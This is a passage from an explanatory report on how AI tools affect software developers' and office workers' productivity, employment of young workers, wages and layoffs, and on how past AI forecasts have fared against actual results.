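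Gains can also be much more uneven than an average suggests. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises data from CircleCI, whose service tests and releases code automatically. Average activity rose 59% in a year, but most of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long the work of individual contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would take an experienced developer without AI. It found that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor's output for the day would take more than 24 hours.

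### From more code to more software

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

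| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage that needs more human judgement. Someone has to decide whether seventeen times as much code is worth having, check it and release it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Their data exclude software that companies write for internal use, which may already have users waiting for it.

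They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25, so extra code does very little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. For a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, METR's formula for research speed-ups gives a fourfold gain from instant coding if the elasticity is 0.5, but only about a 2.5-fold gain if it is 0.25.

### The review bottleneck

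A simpler calculation gives the limit for a developer whose other work AI doesn't touch. Suppose coding takes 30% of the job, and planning, meetings, testing and review take the other 70%:

speed of the whole job = 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ speed of coding)

If coding takes 30% of the time a job requires and AI doubles its speed, the whole job goes 1.18 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the job only 1.43 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7), because the other 70% would still take as long as before.

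More code also means more to review. In the next table, review starts out as 10% of the job, within the 70%.

| Speed of coding | Review takes the same time | Review takes twice as long | Review takes five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 10 times | 1.37 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Instant | 1.43 | 1.25 | 0.91 |

In the last column, the developer ends up slower than before AI. The column has some basis in data. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on two years of data from 22,000 developers, reports a fivefold increase in median review time. That figure may include time a change spent waiting for a reviewer, which delays the product but doesn't take up anyone's working time.

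The 30% is only an assumption. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites monitoring data in which the median developer codes for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI made that coding instant, the whole job would go only 1.12 times as fast. But the 52-minute figure is so low that it probably leaves out the time developers spend reading code and working out what to write.

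That limit assumes AI speeds up only coding, but AI can do other parts of the job too. Faros reports that an AI agent already reviews a quarter of pull requests. If AI made coding instant and halved the time spent on the other 70% of the job, the whole job would be 2.9 times as fast. How far employers can take this depends on whether they can rely on code that no person has checked.

### Whether the code is good enough

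Faros found that developers completed 34% more tasks at high levels of AI adoption, while bugs per developer rose by 54%. Bugs per pull request rose by about 29%, but the average pull request also became 51% bigger, so the number of bugs per line may have fallen. Faros also reports that failures in live systems rose by 243% per pull request but only 58% per month. Both figures can be true of the same teams only if they merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before, which is hard to reconcile with rising output. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about such problems.

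*2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, from Google's DORA research programme, supports the general pattern. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that teams using more AI delivered software faster but less stably.

Code from AI agents is sometimes at least as good as people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests made by five AI agents and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later undid 6.1% of the changes made by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for changes made by people. Results varied between agents, and people may give agents the easier changes.

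Reviewers can also approve changes that don't work as described. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Eighteen worked as claimed, three helped less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. Reviewers can tell whether code looks sensible by reading it, but they have to run it to find out whether it is faster. Only 11% of such changes in the larger dataset came with a performance test.

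Developers seem aware of the problem. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow says 87% now have some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. But the 87% includes people who trust it only for low-risk tasks, so the two figures may not be comparable.

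According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Developers working with AI mostly use it to write code in areas they know well (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to release, run or repair live systems, where a mistake reaches customers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents may not be typical, because they choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels.

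### Support, consulting, law and accounting

Most studies of AI in coding and other office work find gains of 15–50%, according to a review that Demirer and colleagues cite. Most of these estimates are for early tools, mainly chatbots and autocomplete.

The largest study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company didn't assign the assistant at random, so the study compared agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents became faster and better, and those with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality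 of their work fell slightly.

AI can improve consultants' work on some tasks and worsen it on others. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom were randomly given access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. On a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Consultants can't always tell in advance which kind of problem they have, so the average gain on suitable tasks overstates what a firm would get.

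Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had 60 law students do four legal tasks with or without GPT-4. AI made them much faster, but improved their work only slightly and not on every task. In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave students either OpenAI's o1-preview or a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Both tools improved speed and quality. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more invented material, while those using the legal tool invented about as much as students with no AI. Both trials used students as stand-ins for junior lawyers, though students don't risk losing clients.

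The evidence for accounting is weaker. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI reported supporting 55% more clients a week, and firms using it finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The study was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference may arise because well-run firms both adopt AI early and close their books quickly.

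### Novices and experts

Less skilled workers gained most in several of these studies. In the consulting trial, people who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the rest. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that the support assistant had learned what the best agents say and showed it to the others. If so, the best agents gained little because they already knew what to say, and a more capable model might help them more.

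Among developers, the link between experience and benefit is less consistent. AI slowed the experts in METR's study, and the GitHub study found larger effects for less active developers. At Microsoft, both junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers. One engineer there thought agents suited senior developers, who can divide up the work and check the results. He or she doubted that juniors could use agents as effectively, because they "don't know what they don't know". Juniors did merge more pull requests, which seems to count against this, but a senior colleague may have had to check the extra changes, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure how long that took.

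## What has happened to jobs, pay and productivity

Payroll records and national surveys can show whether employers are hiring fewer people, which most productivity studies can't because they follow people who already have jobs. In the United States, total employment has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI has not kept pace.

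### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, using the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

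Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The main result compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Occupations exposed to AI employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with other occupations. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

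The first version of the study, in August 2025, became famous for a figure of 13%. That figure was adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, and the 19% figure is not, so comparing the two exaggerates how much the gap has grown. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The firm-adjusted estimates still show a gap in the same direction, but they have become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

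The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Employment declined most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude, and did not decline similarly where people mainly use Claude for help with their own work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

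Interest rates started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The table gives the results for 22–25-year-olds, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusting for | Difference in employment growth | 95% interval |
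|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Education explains about half. If demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, the lower estimates, which adjust for education, are closer to AI's effect. But AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

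Over-hiring also explains some of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 or so points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, but over-hiring doesn't account for the remaining 17 or so.

A general hiring slump would also hit the youngest workers hardest. Suppose an accounting firm has four employees of each age and recruits only 22-year-olds. If it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, its 22–25 age group shrinks by a quarter and every older group stays the same size. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management blames this kind of "low-hire, low-fire" job market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new recruits.

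The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. ADP's clients tend to be large firms, with more workers in exposed occupations than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, where the interval includes zero. Part of that difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, so the finding is firmer for these office industries than for the whole economy.

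### Studies that find little or no effect

Researchers in Denmark can link survey answers about AI to official records of each person's pay and hours, data that the United States lacks. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations including accounting, law and software development. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or hours through December 2024, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

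Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young Danes in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their young staff any more than other workplaces had. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms stop hiring juniors when they adopt AI.

The Danish finding doesn't rule out AI as a cause. A firm may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, or a firm that adopts AI may win customers from a rival that then stops hiring. In either case, the jobs disappear at firms that haven't adopted AI. The Danish data also end before AI agents came into wide use. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Those states also differ from the rest in other ways.

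The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, tracks the shares of workers of all ages in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI, and whether unemployed people increasingly come from exposed jobs. Its first study, with the Brookings Institution, found both measures largely steady, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on 14 October 2026 still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment.

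Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. He found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. A month earlier, Amodei had returned to his previous warnings, saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

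### How these findings fit together

Most of these results are compatible because the affected group is small. People aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. If the number of young workers in those occupations is 19% lower than it would have been, total employment is only about 1% lower, even if none of the missing workers found a job elsewhere. The Yale researchers could easily miss a change that small when comparing broad shares of the whole workforce.

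The effect on unemployment could be smaller still. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* used a national household survey and found a modest fall in employment among 20–24-year-olds in those occupations between November 2022 and September 2025. If all those missing workers had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by 0.1 percentage points.

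Atkinson and Yamco also point out that unemployment figures by occupation are based on an unemployed person's last job, not the job they want. A computer science graduate who has only worked in a café counts as an employed café worker while in that job, and as an unemployed café worker after losing it. McCrory's comparison would therefore miss this graduate, who never got a programming job.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by looking at recent graduates whatever their last job. From June to August 2026, their unemployment had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the researchers included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. Many young people who can't get AI-exposed jobs may therefore be taking other work,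 which would also explain why total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the ADP data fell by only 2%. Some of them may be earning less or not using their degrees, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

Unlike McCrory, Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Kaymak finds no faster job loss in these occupations, but unemployed workers there are taking longer to find new jobs. Some of the difference between the two studies may arise because Kaymak measures exposure by what AI can do and McCrory by how people use Claude.

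AI is unlikely to be the main reason that finding work has become harder. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) break down the slowdown in job finding between July 2023 and March 2026 by type of worker. Job finding fell most among people with steady work histories in occupations exposed to AI, but they account for at most a third of the overall slowdown. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half.

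### Pay

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis finds that employment in the 10% of industries most exposed to AI has fallen by 1% since late 2022, while total employment has grown by about 2.5%. Yet average weekly wages in those industries rose by 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally. If employers wanted fewer workers in exposed jobs, pay there should have fallen too, or at least grown more slowly.

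Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. In an office with eight experienced accountants on $100,000 and two juniors on $60,000, the average is $92,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises by almost 9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by following people who stayed at the same firm, and found that their basic pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

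Davis thinks AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and makes experience more valuable. To test this, he compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in 205 occupations. Greater exposure to AI was associated with wage growth about 0.3 percentage points a year slower in occupations where experience adds nothing to pay, and about 0.2 points faster where it adds most. Lawyers are in the second group, so the result is more encouraging for established lawyers than for people trying to enter the profession.

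### Software developers

The figures for software developers depend on whether the researcher counts an industry or an occupation, and on the starting date. Davis finds that employment in computer systems design, an industry that builds software for other firms, has fallen by 5% since autumn 2022, while average pay there has risen by 16.7%. Lemire counts developers as an occupation and finds that they made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021. Technology companies hired heavily between 2021 and late 2022, so Lemire's comparison includes the boom, while Davis's starts near its peak.

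Job adverts show weaker demand for work that AI can do. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, compared adverts in Texas for occupations within the same industry. By early 2025, an occupation in which AI could automate 10 percentage points more of the tasks had about 8% fewer adverts than expected from that comparison. Software development and web design are among the occupations most exposed to automation. The decline is relative to other occupations, so it is compatible with the later 15% rise in software listings that Tech Times UK reported. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all online job adverts in Texas by 2.6% in 2025.

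New graduates have done worse than the profession as a whole. Tech Times UK reported a 20% fall in young developers' employment. Yet according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22–25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since narrowed. The faster growth would be odd if employers no longer valued young developers, but it could happen if companies cut their lowest-paid junior posts first.

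In 2022, a change in American tax law stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. This could explain part of the fall among developers, but it can't explain the wider pattern, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the same gap among young workers when they leave out computer occupations. Job-finding rates for young graduates in all fields have also been declining since 2000, according to research described by Nemecek.

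### The national totals

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the same as at the start of 2025. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions also lowered the September and October jobs figures by 57,000 and 21,000, according to Gould's *A weakening labor market*. Hiring is clearly weak, but monthly totals don't show why.

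Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike the observed fall of 700,000, the 1.5 million estimate depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the shortfall.

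US productivity growth is unremarkable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range over the past two years. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, published by the International Business Times in December 2026, says 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI that replaced workers would reduce labour's share, but the share had been falling slowly since long before ChatGPT. The measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it isn't comparable with the shares in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

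These totals could hide a sizeable effect. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so a tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate is about 170,000 people. The rate often moves by that much from month to month, so AI could have put several hundred thousand people out of work over three years without producing a recognisable change in the rate.

AI's effects are no easier to detect in productivity figures. American workers were using AI for about 5.2% of their hours in early 2026. If AI made those hours 30% more productive, total output per hour would be about 1.6% higher. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons.

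### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month.

The count is weak evidence of AI's effect because it relies on what companies choose to announce. A bank might hire 1,000 too many people in 2021 and dismiss 1,000 in 2026, just as it introduces an AI system. Its managers can tell investors that they misjudged demand or that they are ahead in AI, and the second explanation is better for the share price. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear a backlash. Even an honest manager may not know how many people the company would have kept without AI. The count also omits reduced hiring, where most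 studies find the effect.

Unemployment insurance claims avoid part of this problem because they show who lost a job without relying on the employer's explanation. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow job loss in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. If that evidence holds up, the damage in California includes layoffs as well as slower hiring.

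Employers show little sign of planning mass layoffs. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* reports that nearly half of businesses in the St. Louis Fed's district expect AI to have no noticeable effect on staffing over the next year.

### What each view would have predicted

National totals look ordinary four years after ChatGPT's release, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, since they expect change to take decades. The Danish results also fit their view, because most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots without any measurable change in pay or hours. The gap among young workers is harder for them to explain if AI caused it, because it began to open in 2023, when the tools were much weaker and few firms had reorganised around them. That early start is also a good reason to suspect other causes.

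Economists such as Autor and Garicano expect jobs to change more than they disappear. They would have predicted stable total employment, new tasks, and losses where AI takes over work that is easy to separate from the rest of a job. There is some evidence for all three. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the technology took on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. This view fits the evidence best so far, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because in its models employment and wages can rise or fall depending on which tasks AI takes over and on the elasticity of demand.

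Forecasts of rapid replacement are mostly for years still to come. In May 2025 Amodei forecast 10–20% unemployment in one to five years, and the one-year mark has passed with unemployment close to 4%. Such a change might start with a fall in junior hiring, but the fall would have to speed up to match his forecast. The gap among young workers grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which is less than the half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei said AI could eliminate.

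## How earlier forecasts turned out

Amodei's forecast of mass job loss has not yet reached its deadline, but many other AI forecasts have. Since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores. Most expected little effect on total employment by now, and they were right, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The people who expected jobs to vanish too soon were mainly technologists, though that mistake is often attributed to experts in general.

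### Forecasts of test scores

In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, weapons and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, that came due first. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

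| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, and both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, the specialists' was 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

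The forecasters' four low guesses about AI are weaker evidence of bias than they look. If forecasters were as likely to guess too low as too high, and the results were independent, the chance of guessing too low on all four would be one in 16. But the results were linked, because better language models raised all four. If the results always moved together, the chance would be one in two.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

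Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the monthly survey that began in 2025, can so far be checked only on individual questions. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It solved five of 15 problems, so that result rests on very few successes.

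In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

People who expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts. The AI Digest, a website that runs forecasting surveys, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with what happened.

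| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

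This group's benchmark forecasts were too high on one test, too low on two and almost exact on the others. Its biggest miss was underestimating revenue, which is some evidence of adoption because it reflects what customers pay for AI. Forecasters underestimated revenue again in 2026, when superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters have therefore underestimated some kinds of adoption as well as capability.

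### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

The forecast depended mostly on which past trend would continue. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 196 days, its average since 2019, it would grow from five hours to about 18 within a year. At the pace since 2024, doubling every 89 days, it would reach about 86 hours. Cotra could not tell whether the recent speed-up would last, and chose a figure slightly above what the slower trend implied.

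Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

By November, public models had reached 27 hours, which is close to the January median, but METR measured this on harder tasks than Cotra had in mind. The January forecast was therefore probably too low, and the March one remains untested.

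### A Millennium problem ahead of schedule

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the expert panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. In mid-2026, 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) still expected AI to solve one in December 2035, though their question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

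In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it into a form that a computer could check.

That result bears on a forecast in Asterisk's joint essay of November 2025 that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what "independently" means. People at OpenAI chose the problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI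 denies having seen that work.

But a doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by a supervisor has still made a discovery. By that standard, the forecast has failed for mathematics, more than two years early. Besides Navier–Stokes, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The forecast may still hold for experimental sciences, where AI has to wait for laboratory results.

The essay's authors also expected people to be doing most jobs in early 2029, and nothing in 2026 counts against that.

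### The survey's software thresholds

The 2030 scenarios from Karger and colleagues provide another way to check AI's pace. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of one-day freelance software jobs, and in the moderate one it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days.

A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 73% of eight-hour tasks and 42% of forty-hour tasks if it had the same success curve as GPT-5. That would put AI past the slow threshold but well short of the moderate one. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, 41%, is less favourable, but it combines software with design and video.

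AI is therefore close to the slow scenario's threshold for software, and may have passed it, four years early. The survey also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people, which neither test shows. People who thought the slow scenario likely because they expected slow progress in software now have reason to reconsider, but those who thought so because of household robots have less.

### Hinton and the radiologists

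At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made the most famous failed forecast about AI and jobs. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast about AI's capability and his advice about careers have had different outcomes.

AI is now routine in medical imaging. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI products with regulatory clearance, which spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. The magazine concludes that Hinton was not wrong about the technology. That conclusion is too generous, because hundreds of products that each help with one step don't prove that AI reads scans better than a radiologist overall.

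Hinton's advice against a career in radiology was clearly bad. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Neiman Health Policy Institute figures cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). There is still a shortage of radiologists, and some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month.

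Hinton's inference was wrong because a radiologist also compares the scan with the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, talks to other doctors and signs the report. Demand for scans grew too, partly because the population is ageing. That growth would probably have happened without AI, so the shortage is not evidence that AI creates radiology jobs. AI may have prevented a worse shortage. The count of radiologists also stops in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

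### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They worked in three steps:

1. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations to be either fully automatable or not.
2. A statistical model learned how those judgements related to skills that computers found difficult, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity.
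3. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. "High risk" meant above 70%.

Frey and Osborne estimated that technology could take over 47% of American jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. They said they were not trying to predict how many jobs it would actually take over, so their figure concerns only capability, the first of the four steps from capability to job loss. Many readers still took it to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. That prediction has failed so far, because total American employment has grown since 2013.

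Frey and Osborne's total is almost impossible to score because its date is so loose and it doesn't forecast employment. Their ranking of occupations is easier to check. They found that better-paid and better-educated workers were at lower risk, whereas language models affect many well-paid occupations. They gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable and application software developers about 4%. AI has since advanced fastest in software, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that accountants' employment will grow. Karger and colleagues still call the study the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to computerisation, but it was a poor guide to which office work AI would be able to do first.

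### Executives' deadlines

AI executives have often predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human. None of the three was about job losses. The site names no author, has AI models check its verdicts, and picks the most publicized predictions, so its tally of one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

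Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in the question, having argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. The two assessments are compatible, because a claim can miss its deadline and come true a year later. That delay would matter to an employer planning next year's hiring, but might not matter to someone choosing a degree.

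### From famous cases to a general rule

Experts have sometimes overestimated AI's capabilities. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award in computing and the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. More than 60 years later, they still can't. The recent underestimates all come from one period of unusually fast progress, so a forecaster who assumed that experts would keep underestimating AI would do badly if progress slowed.

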